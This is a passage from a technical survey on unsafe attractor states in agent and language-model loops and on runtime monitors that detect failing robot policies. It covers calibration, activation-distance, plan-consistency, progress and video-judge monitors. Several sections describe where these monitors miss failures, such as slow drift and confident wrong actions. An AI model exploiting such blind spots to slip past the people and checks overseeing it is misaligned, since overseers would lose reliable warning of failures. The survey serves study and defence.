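f(e) = e + e(e − 0.3)(1 − e)

The added term is negative when e is between 0 and 0.3 and positive when e is between 0.3 and 1. An error that starts at 0.25 therefore shrinks to 0, and one that starts at 0.35 grows to 1:

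| Cycle | Start at 0.25 | Start at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The map has three fixed points, where f(e) = e. The slope of f at a fixed point is the gain for small deviations from it:

- At 0, the slope is 0.7, so a small error loses about 30% of its size per cycle.
- At 0.3, the slope is 1.21, so any deviation grows by about 21% per cycle. This point is the threshold between the two basins.
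- At 1, the slope is 0.3, so a small deviation from the wrong plan loses about 70% of its size per cycle. The loop returns to the wrong plan faster than it returns to correct operation.

A small extra error changes the outcome only near the threshold of 0.3. An extra 0.05 moves an agent from 0.10 to 0.15, where it still recovers, but moves another from 0.28 to 0.33, where it ends up fully committed to the wrong plan. Corrections work the same way. Subtracting 0.05 lets an agent at 0.33 recover but has no lasting effect on one at 0.95. An agent at 0 enters the wrong plan after an error of just over 0.3, while an agent at 1 needs a correction of more than 0.7 to leave it.

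A small error that recurs at every cycle can remove the safe state. If each cycle adds 0.01, the agent settles at about 0.04 instead of 0, and the threshold drops to about 0.25. If each cycle adds 0.02, the term that shrinks errors is never large enough to cancel it, and every run ends in the wrong plan. Starting from 0, the agent takes about 110 cycles to reach 0.3 and about a dozen more to reach full commitment. For most of those 110 cycles, the error is small and nearly constant, so a short test could miss the problem.

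### How the inspection robot gets trapped

Suppose the inspection robot has photographed its gauge and is heading back to the dock with 60% of its charge. Its memory still contains the outdated note that recommends the side corridor, which builders have closed. The trip would use 15 percentage points of charge through the side corridor if it were open, and it uses 35 by an open detour. The planner accepts a route only if it leaves a reserve of 10 points, so the robot needs 25% charge for the side corridor and 45% for the detour.

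The robot reaches the builders' barrier, treats it as a temporary obstruction, backs off and tries again. The false note stays in memory because the robot records each failure as a short delay. Every failed attempt uses 6 points.

| Failed attempts | Charge left | Planner's rule allows the detour | Robot could reach the dock by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 48% | yes | yes |
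| 3 | 42% | no | yes |
| 4 | 36% | no | yes, barely |
| 5 | 30% | no | no |

The feedback comes from the battery, because the wrong plan uses up the charge that the alternative needs. After the third failure, the planner's rule excludes the detour, although a person could still save the robot by waiving the reserve. After the fifth, the robot no longer has enough charge to reach the dock by any open route. After the sixth, it has 24% left, so the planner's rule excludes even the blocked corridor. The robot then stops at the barrier, where it is a hazard if the barrier is next to a fire exit.

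Removing the original error helps only if someone does it early enough. If someone deletes the false note at 48% charge, the robot goes home by the detour, but by 42% it has no permitted route even without the note. If someone recharges the robot to 60% and leaves the note in place, the robot returns to the barrier and again loses the charge it needs to leave. The attractor is the final state, with the robot stopped at the barrier. The retries before it are a transient, because the charge is lower each time.

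The edge of the basin depends on the robot's starting charge. A rule that discards a note after three failures would save a robot that started with at least 63% charge, but it would take effect too late to save this one.

### What would prove an attractor

To show that a robot has an unsafe attractor, an experimenter would need three kinds of evidence, besides showing that the state is dangerous:

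- **Return after a disturbance:** the experimenter copies a simulated run at the suspected attractor, slightly changes the robot's position, charge or memory, and checks whether it comes back. Undisturbed copies are needed for comparison, because random outputs can make even identical runs diverge.
- **Many starting points with one end state:** runs with different tasks, routes and charge levels end in the same place.
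- **An estimated basin:** the experimenter samples starting states as often as they occur in ordinary work and counts how many lead to the attractor. If 30 of 1,000 do, the basin covers about 3% of ordinary operation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

If the agent's outputs are random, runs from the same starting state can end differently. The experimenter then has to run the agent several times from each starting state, and could draw the basin's edge at the states from which half of the runs end in the attractor.

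### Attractors in language-model output

Researchers have come closest to these tests with language models that repeatedly process their own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a text and then keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds in total. The texts settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. With GPT-4o, versions two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 between a single ordinary paraphrase and its source.

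The cycle also withstood disturbance. When the experimenters replaced words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round, the similarity fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Switching between models or prompts did not remove the cycle either. This is good evidence that a text returns to its cycle after a disturbance, but each text had its own cycle, so it doesn't show that many starting points lead to the same end. The experimenters also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which probably made the texts converge more.

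#### Many starts, few ends

In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word. In 20,000 generations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". GPT-5 Nano produced 645, so the tendency to settle on a few words varies greatly between models.

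Song and colleagues also estimated a potential V, which works like height in a landscape. If T(f→g) is the probability of moving from state f to state g, then

log [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = β(V(f) − V(g))

where β is a scaling constant. The agent tends to move downhill. In a second experiment, an agent proposed formulas to fit a set of data, and about 70% of its most likely moves went downhill. But the formulas lower down did not necessarily fit the data better, so an agent can be drawn towards answers that are no improvement.

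Conversations may have attractors too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics. The debates began alike, but the meaning of the text drifted towards regions typical of each model. The debates reached similar regions when both copies had neutral roles and when they repeated selected debates with new random seeds. Ko and Geiping also describe a 2025 Anthropic report in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols.

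Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own responses. They report that it exceeds one for every model, but it can't fall below one because the distance already includes that spread. Two models with identical distributions of responses would score about two, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.08, scored far above that.

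#### How long a disturbance lasts

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested most directly whether a model returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Kaplanski had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps, inserted a passage partway through, and grouped the results into clusters by meaning. Even without an insertion, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens (about 300 words) raised this to 67%, so ordinary randomness accounted for about half of the 67%.

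Runs were more likely to stay away from their original cluster when the loop kept more text. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When it kept everything, about 50% did, rising to 75–80% for 1,500-token insertions. Discarding old text makes a lasting disturbance less likely, but as Kaplanski points out, it also makes a loop that has gone wrong harder to correct. A robot that drops old text from its prompt could lose a person's warning that the side corridor is closed.

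A loop's instructions also affect whether it settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two loops for 50 steps each from the same sentence. The loop that repeatedly made the sentence more fluent settled in a stable region of meaning, while the one that repeatedly summarised and negated it did not. Because the experiment used only one starting sentence, it can't estimate the basin, which is the set of starting points that lead to the same region.

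#### Drift that levels off

Some studies of long conversations find that drift stops growing, which would fit an attractor. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several models' word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference for staying on task. The divergence stayed within a limited range. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

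Dongre and colleagues' results count against unlimited growth in divergence within conversations of the length they tested (eight turns in one of the two tasks), but they don't show that anything pulls the model back towards an equilibrium. To test for such a pull, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the change in divergence at the next turn from its present level. A negative slope means that high values tend to fall. However, unrelated random numbers also have a slope of −1 in this test, because a high number is usually followed by a lower one, and four of the six fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.25.

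None of these end states is physically dangerous. The experiments show that feedback through text can produce something like an attractor, but a robot also receives new camera images that could break the pattern.

### Evidence from robots

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that repetition loops were a common failure for every policy it tested on the SO-101 robot arm. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* explains how harmless demonstrations can create such a loop. Suppose one demonstration moves from A to B and another from B back to A. If the images don't show which demonstration the robot is following, it can combine the two and cycle between A and B indefinitely. In practice, a policy that repeated a cycle once was likely to repeat it many times. Longer action chunks help by carrying the robot past the ambiguous point before it chooses again.

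*SeedPolicy* (2026) shows a similar failure on a real robot. The robot had to move a block and then bring it back. Once the block was back, the scene looked the same as at the start, and a policy without enough memory stalled.

These cases may be attractors, but repetition alone doesn't show that a robot would return to the loop after being disturbed. Some are clearly weaker candidates. Zenkri and Brock's lockbox agent eventually broke out of its loops, and it looped less often when some of the reports it received were false. The docking loop in Butter-Bench depended on software outside the planner.

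*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a basin test. The experimenters locked one of the robot's joints for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task. This suggests that successful operation has a limited basin and that a long enough fault pushes the robot out of it. The result isn't evidence of an *unsafe* attractor, because the failed runs could have ended in many different states.

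The closest example to a harmful attractor in a robot is Howard's simulated agent, which learns to fear certain places. The fear can persist even when the agent can see the whole map, and the agent then keeps taking long detours although a safe, shorter route exists. Howard counts the delay as harm if the robot is on its way to help someone. But this agent, too, moves through a small grid world that is far simpler than a building.

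### Is "attractor" only a metaphor?

A critic could object that the classical definition doesn't fit agents built on language models. Their context grows with every step, so they never return exactly to an earlier state. Their outputs are also partly random, so any loop with even a small chance of a different action will eventually end. Some researchers who use the term accept part of this objection. Kaplanski says his clusters show where texts end up but do not prove that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

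Metastability, a weaker concept from the theory of random systems, avoids both problems. A metastable state is one that a system stays in for a long time before leaving by chance. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a formal version, in which a set of states is metastable if the process returns to the set much more easily than it moves between the states in it. It is then useful to ask how long the system takes to escape.

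Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this for two small, older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. When each model always chose the most likely next token, 37 of 40 prompts ended in a loop of repeated text. With some randomness, the chance of leaving the loop during one repetition is approximately

m · e^(−Δ/T)

Here T is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Δ is the smallest gap in the loop between the model's score for the repeating token and its score for the best alternative, and m is the number of alternatives with that gap. The formula has the same form as the one Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 for a particle escaping an energy well through random motion.

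The loops became harder to leave with each repetition. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one alternative and a temperature of 0.5, the formula gives about a 1 in 100 chance of escape at the sixth repetition and 1 in 1,400 at the twentieth. The gap eventually stopped growing, so escape was always possible. Farid accepts that the full context never repeats and applies the idea of a loop only to the most recent tokens.

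For safety, it doesn't matter whether a robot would eventually escape an unsafe state if it does harm first. Suppose that after each failure at the barrier, the inspection robot has a 10% chance of choosing the detour instead of trying again. With unlimited charge, it would almost certainly take the detour eventually. But it has only two chances, after the first and second failures, before the planner's rule excludes the detour. Its chance of getting home is therefore 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

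Noise can also push an agent out of correct operation. According to Kramers's formula, the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. If we treat the threshold map as a smooth landscape, the barrier to leaving the wrong plan is nearly ten times as high as the barrier to entering it. Noise that pushed the agent into the wrong plan once in a thousand cycles would practically never push it out again.

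The objection is therefore right about the strict definition, but it doesn't remove the danger. "Attractor" is a reasonable shorthand if the robot returns to the dangerous state after small disturbances and would take longer to escape it than to cause harm. Both conditions can be measured, but the studies above don't establish them for a physically dangerous state in a working robot.

### Is stopping a safe attractor?

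Engineers often design robots to stop when something goes wrong, which deliberately makes standing still an attractor. This usually works for a robot arm bolted to a table. Its brakes hold it in place, a nudge doesn't restart it, and waiting does little harm.

A stopped state is safe only if it is safe wherever the robot might enter it and stays safe as the world changes. A car that stops in a live traffic lane fails the first condition. A robot that stops in an empty corridor can fail the second if a fire alarm goes off and people need to get past. Some machines also need power and control just to stay where they are. A drone falls if it switches off its motors and drains its battery if it hovers.

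Getting to the stopped state can also cause harm, as when the Cruise car moved off to pull over and dragged the woman underneath it. Howard describes another risk he calls paralysis, in which the robot keeps planning but never moves because doing nothing always looks slightly better than any available step. The delay can harm someone who is waiting for the robot's help.

The inspection robot can stop most safely early on. Suppose it stops clear of the fire exit after its second failure, with 48% charge, and uses two percentage points an hour while it waits. Someone then has 90 minutes to correct its memory before its charge drops below the 45% it needs for the detour.

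## Monitoring single stages while the robot runs

The inspection robot can stop early only if a runtime monitor, a program that checks the agent while it runs, detects that the run is going wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Engineers can attach one to any stage. Simple examples are validity checks on retrieved memories and detectors for repeated actions. Most recent research concerns VLAs, where one network does the work of several stages, so the monitor has to use the network's inputs, outputs or activations (the numbers it computes in between).

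### The monitoring problem

Let τₜ be everything the robot has observed and done up to step t. A monitor turns τₜ into a score s(τₜ), and a higher score means that the run looks worse. For a threshold δ, the detection time T is the first step at which s(τₜ) > δ, or infinity if the score never gets that high. With a time limit of H steps, researchers judge a monitor by:

- **False alarms:** P(T ≤ H | the run succeeds)
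- **Missed failures:** P(T > H | the run fails)
- **Time of detection:** the average T over the failures it detects

No single measure is enough to judge a monitor, because one that always raises an alarm at the first step misses no failures and has no delay, while one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) aims for few false alarms and early detection. Taken literally, a monitor could meet this goal by quickly catching a few obvious failures and missing the rest. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting a missed failure as detected at the very end of the run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about timing and also reports how many failures a monitor detects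 before they begin.

How far to trust an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. If a share π of runs fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share d of failed runs and a share f of successful ones, the probability that an alarm is right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A monitor might detect 80% of failing runs and raise a false alarm on 5% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, as in many test sets, 94% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% of runs fail, 25% are correct, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

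### Setting the threshold

Most of these studies set the threshold by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. The engineer records the highest score in each of n successful runs, sorts these scores, and puts the threshold near the top. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 50 runs and a threshold at the 49th-lowest score, the next successful run causes a false alarm only if it ranks 50th or 51st, a probability of 2/51, or about 4%. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score can only limit this probability to 1/11, or about 9%. Limiting it to 5% takes at least 19 runs.

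The threshold can also change during a run, since scores may rise at difficult moments such as a grasp even when all is well. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use

ζₜ = μₜ + hσₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the average and spread of the score at step t in one group of successful runs. They choose h so that only a share α of a second group ever crosses the line. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold because the length of a run varied too much in some of their tasks to compare runs step by step.

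#### When the guarantee weakens

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained and calibrated monitors in 14 separate experiments. Constant conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new tasks. The result on familiar tasks is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average, so individual thresholds can miss the target. On new tasks, the argument about ranks no longer holds. If an unfamiliar kitchen raises every score a little, more successful runs rank near the top and cause false alarms, while lower scores cause the monitor to miss more failures.

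The alternative method looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, limits false alarms and detects a minimum share of failures early. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every experiment where the method found such a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those experiments. The method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. Its percentages therefore probably leave out the hardest cases, which the older method's percentages include. Finding no threshold is still useful, because the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

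Engineers can also make the calibration data more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the data for SAFE, a 2025 monitor that reads a VLA's activations. On a real arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one VLA. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. The paper acknowledges that varied data don't restore the formal guarantee.

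### Distance from the training data

A monitor can check how unusual a VLA's activations are. Let x be a list of activations, μ their average in the training data, and Σ the matrix that describes how they normally vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A deviation of 0.3 in a single activation gives d² = 9 if the activation's standard deviation is 0.1, but only d² = 1 if its standard deviation is 0.3.

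VLA-FAIL, published in June 2026, uses this distance as one of its two signals. It takes the activations just before the network's last layer, calculates a distance for each action in the planned chunk, and keeps the largest. The VLAs in the study generate actions from random noise. Different noise would change the activations even if the image stayed the same, so the monitor uses the same noise every time.

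This signal can detect slow drift because it compares every state with a fixed reference. A robot that strays a little further at each step will eventually reach states that look unfamiliar. But the score doesn't rise if the robot drifts into a state that looks familiar. For example, if the inspection robot is in an identical-looking corridor one floor down, the score stays low because its activations look normal.

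The signal also fails to distinguish unfamiliar situations from failing ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that first appeared in 2024. In one test, two simulated mobile robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors that measured similarity to earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successful ones.

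### Disagreement between successive plans

When a policy carries out only part of each action chunk, successive chunks overlap. If it plans 16 movements at a time and carries out eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one, so a monitor can compare them. The plans differ if the arm keeps switching between going left and right around an obstacle.

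Sentinel's version is called STAC. Two plans can differ by chance when both routes are good, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total is too high. With the unfamiliar boxes, it detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs.

VLA-FAIL's second signal needs only one plan at a time. It measures the average gap between the hand positions in the old and new plans and divides it by the range of the planned movement, so a one-centimetre gap counts for more in slow, precise work. Each new score is 90% of the previous score plus 10% of the new measurement, so one change of plan has little effect but repeated changes raise an alarm.

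Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on LIBERO-Plus and on six real manipulation tasks, with about 80 runs per VLA on each real task. They compared it with STAC, a measure of how varied the sampled plans are (from FIPER, a 2025 monitor), and a method based on the policy's training loss. All three needed 32 samples at every step and were too slow to use in real time, whereas VLA-FAIL added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each call. VLA-FAIL ranked among the top three methods on nearly all tasks.

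The better signal depended on how the robot failed. Disagreement between plans worked well when the arm made rapid, jerky movements. On a block task with π0.5, disagreement had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for the distance signal. Distance tended to work better when the robot retried an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement. On a drawer task with X-VLA, distance scored 0.90, compared with 0.83 for disagreement.

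STAC's results also vary widely between studies. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tests with π0.5, STAC had an AUROC of 0.48. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results may vary because jerky movement is a common sign of failure in some policies but rare in others.

#### Why a wrong action can look consistent

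A consistency check compares the policy's plans with one another but doesn't test whether they fit the robot's surroundings. If a robot keeps reaching for a missing bottle, as in the LIBERO-PRO experiments, each new image and plan is almost the same as the last. The disagreement between plans is then close to zero, as it would be for a robot walking steadily down an empty corridor.

Agia measured this weakness on tasks where the policy mostly failed without moving erratically. STAC detected 44% of the failures. The full Sentinel system, which also uses a vision-language model to judge the video, detected 93%, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher than STAC's.

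Seligmann and colleagues warn that both VLA-FAIL signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Ignored instructions could be common. In Fang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT usually carried out its old training task instead of the one it was given, presumably with smooth movements.

Slow drift can go undetected for the same reason. If the robot's planned heading turns a tenth of a degree in the same direction with each new plan, any two successive plans nearly agree, but after 300 plans the robot is heading 30 degrees off course. Adding up the differences helps only if the drift makes them larger than the ordinary variation between plans.

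### Failure scores learned from activations

Engineers can train a small network to find signs of failure instead of choosing them in advance. SAFE trains such a network on activations from successful and failed runs, but it labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the grasp is mislabelled as a failure.

Park and colleagues' detector, published in May 2026, needs to know only whether each run succeeded. Its training has two parts:

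- The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The detector can therefore give most of a failed run a low score.
- Within a failed run, the detector takes the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure. The average score after that point must exceed the average before it.

The estimated start was close to the one GPT-5.2 marked on the videos. For OpenVLA, the estimated start came on average 42% of the way through a run, compared with 40% for the marked start.

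The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks the detector was not trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The second row uses a method from FAIL-Detect, a 2025 monitor that learns how probable each set of activations is.

| Monitor | OpenVLA on LIBERO | π0 on LIBERO | π0.5 on VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
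| Mahalanobis distance | 51.3% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| FAIL-Detect | 54.5% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| STAC | 62.4% | 49.0% | 59.1% |
| FIPER's plan variation | 60.4% | 60.9% | 59.1% |
| SAFE (better version) | 77.5% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| Park and colleagues | 83.4% | 89.2% | 71.3% |

The advantage was small on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, where a simple comparison with the most similar stored activations reached 70.4%. On a real arm, the new detector scored 91% and 97% on two sets of new tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. All these figures are averages over false-alarm targets of 15% to 25%, which would be too high for a robot that works all day.

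A learned score can respond to gradual change if the detector has a memory. For π0, a detector that uses a sequence of activations reached 88.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one that scores each moment separately. But the simulation detectors used only the last 16 blocks of activations, or 64 steps for OpenVLA, so drift that is much slower than this could look normal throughout.

#### Detecting a failure before it begins

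Podolinsky and colleagues reasoned that a detector trained on what happens after a mistake learns to recognise failures that have already occurred, so they trained theirs only on the steps before the mistake. They measured the share of failures it detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20%.

The detector scored 39% to 48% on new tasks in simulation, depending on the test. On a real robot, it scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on new ones, where SAFE scored 25.1%. Early warning on new tasks with a real robot was therefore only slightly better than chance.

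### Estimates of task progress

Progress Probes, published in October 2026, use a simpler signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues took successful runs of length L and labelled each step t with the share of the run still to come, 1 − t/L. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this share from π0.5's activations. During a new run, the score is

s = ẑ − (1 − t/L̄)

where ẑ is the predicted share remaining and L̄ is the average length of a successful run. A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule.

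This can catch a repeated action that looks consistent. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps on average and the robot gets stuck at step 30, with 70% of the task remaining. If the prediction stays at 70%, the robot falls another percentage point behind the average run with each step. With a threshold of 0.25, the alarm goes off at step 56. Slow drift also raises the score if it delays the task. But a robot working steadily at two-thirds of the usual speed would cause a false alarm at step 76.

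In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 runs, half of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the better version of SAFE, which had also trained on failed runs. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the monitor detected 19% of failures by the halfway point of the run, 54% by the three-quarter mark and 64% by the end.

The score depends partly on elapsed time. If a robot is still working at step 200, the expected share remaining is −1, so the score is at least 1 even if the activations indicate that the task is finished. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, but the comparison doesn't include a plain timer. The activations still seem to matter. When Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the same score from other models' activations, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.88, below the 0.93 they report for π0.5 in that comparison.

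They also tested six tasks on a real Franka arm, with 20 runs each. This time, the AUROC measured how well the score separated failed moments from normal ones. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. They report an average of 0.78, the highest of any method. But the plain mean of the six task scores is 0.72, below FAIL-Detect's 0.76, so the claimed lead depends on how they calculated the average.

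Progress checks can miss an error like the coffee bean spill, because an arm can spill beans while moving through the task on schedule, and the spill takes up only a small part of the image. A policy that fetches the wrong object may also appear to make normal progress, since the progress estimate comes from the policy's own activations.

### A model that judges the video

A separate vision-language model can compare what the robot has done with what it was asked to do. Sentinel gives the model the task description, the images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes out its reasoning, then classifies the run as fine or failing. It needs the whole sequence of images. When GPT-4o received only one image in the box task, it classified every run as a failure.

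On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, GPT-4o detected 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 successful runs. STAC detected 8 failures and raised one false alarm. Together they detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm. Because there were only 20 runs, the combination's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 75%.

A video judge can detect slow drift if the change becomes visible, but it often responds late. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took 14 seconds on average to answer, though newer models may be faster. Park and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for their own detector. Their scoring rule probably put Qwen3-VL-8B at a disadvantage, because they counted a whole run as a failure if the model judged even one frame to be a failure.

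### Drift that builds up over many runs

Most of these monitors start afresh with each run. A camera that works loose over several weeks may change every score slightly without pushing any run over the threshold.

Adding up scores can reveal such a change. Suppose a monitor's score normally averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a loose camera raises the average to 1.2. A single score still has only about a 0.4% chance of exceeding 2. But the sum of 100 independent scores, normally about 100 with a standard deviation of 3, rises to about 120, so a threshold of 110 would almost always detect the change.

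Sequential tests can detect a change in the data, and an engineer can check the result at any time. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the data have changed. If they haven't, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. In one simulation of gradual drift in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), every method of this kind detected the change in every trial, after a median of 41 to 47 observations.

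Robots are harder to monitor in this way because each camera image closely resembles the one before, and the standard test assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) therefore tests whether each change of state fits a model of the system.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) applies a sequential test to software that estimates a robot's state from its sensors. In 20 trials at each level of drift, the test raised an alarm 0 times for small drift, 3 times for medium drift and 9 times for large drift, so it missed even large drift in more than half of the trials.

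### Task failure and danger

Nearly all of these studies measure whether a monitor detects task failure, which is not the same as danger. A robot can fail harmlessly, for example by dropping a sponge, and it can also endanger someone while completing its task, for example by swinging a knife past their face as it delivers it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and five runs are dangerous, two of them failures and three successes. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes would flag only about two of the five dangerous runs, if its alarms are otherwise unrelated to danger. Calibration could make this worse because it treats every successful run as normal, so a near miss in a successful run can raise the alarm threshold.

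Knowing the type of failure would help an operator choose a response. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector sorts failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On new tasks with a real robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always choosing the most common type. The types also describe what went wrong with the task rather than how dangerous the failure is, so a "bad grasp" could involve a sponge or a pan of hot oil.

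To detect danger, a monitor needs a definition of it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check explicit logical rules from those that rely on heuristics or implicit definitions of error. An explicit rule might limit the arm's speed whenever a person is within a metre. Such a rule applies whether or not the task is going well, but it works only if perception detects the person and someone has anticipated the hazard.

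The time available also depends on the hazard. Agia argues that erratic movement needs a fast alarm, while a lack of progress doesn't require immediate action. This is reasonable for an arm that has stalled over a table, but the inspection robot at the barrier loses its last permitted route home after its third failed attempt, so an alarm about its lack of progress has to come before then. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.8 metres away will hit it in 0.9 seconds, far less time than GPT-4o needed to judge a video.

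## Monitoring the whole chain and choosing a safe response

At the builders' barrier, every stage of the inspection robot can look normal. The camera detects an obstacle, the memory lists the side corridor as open, and the planner produces a route that would be sensible if the corridor were open. A monitor attached to only one stage might never raise an alarm. A chain monitor compares the stages' outputs with one another and over time, so it can detect that the camera and the memory disagree.

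### The parts of a chain monitor

A complete chain monitor would have five parts:

- **A shared log** stores each belief with its source and age. "The side corridor is open" becomes "open, according to a patrol note, 21 days old".
- **Contracts** state what each stage assumes about its input. The planner might require a position that is accurate to 15 centimetres and less than half a second old.
- **Uncertainty** travels with each estimate, so the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.
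- **Effect checks** compare the predicted result of an action with what the sensors observe afterwards.
- **A safety filter** checks the final command before it reaches the motors.

A contract check can use only the information in the message. If the perception software reports that a position is accurate to within 10 centimetres, the position passes the planner's check even if it is a metre off. To catch the error, the system has to compare the position with a second source, such as a count of the robot's steps.

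The log helps show whether a second source is independent of the first. Suppose the memory and the current plan both list the corridor as open. If the plan's entry came from the memory, the two entries are only one piece of evidence.

### Perception contracts

Perception contracts make the agreement between perception and control exact. Let x be the true state, e the conditions (such as fog) and h(x, e) the output of the perception software. The contract M gives, for each state, the set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce there. It has to meet two conditions:

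- **Conformance:** h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state in the safe set and all the conditions covered.
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the system in the safe set.

A running robot doesn't know x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore work backwards from the output y to the states that could have produced it:

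M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For example, it subtracts the largest possible measurement error from the measured distance to a wall, as with measurement-robust barrier functions.

The tests used simulated cars that had to stay in their lane behind another car, with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

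Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to broken conformance, meaning that the true state lay outside the calculated set. They had trained a network on recorded data to estimate this set, and on new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, only about 1% of runs with 50 readings would have none. The successful runs therefore probably contained misses too, and the outcome may have depended on when the misses happened.

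### Logical rules for the planner

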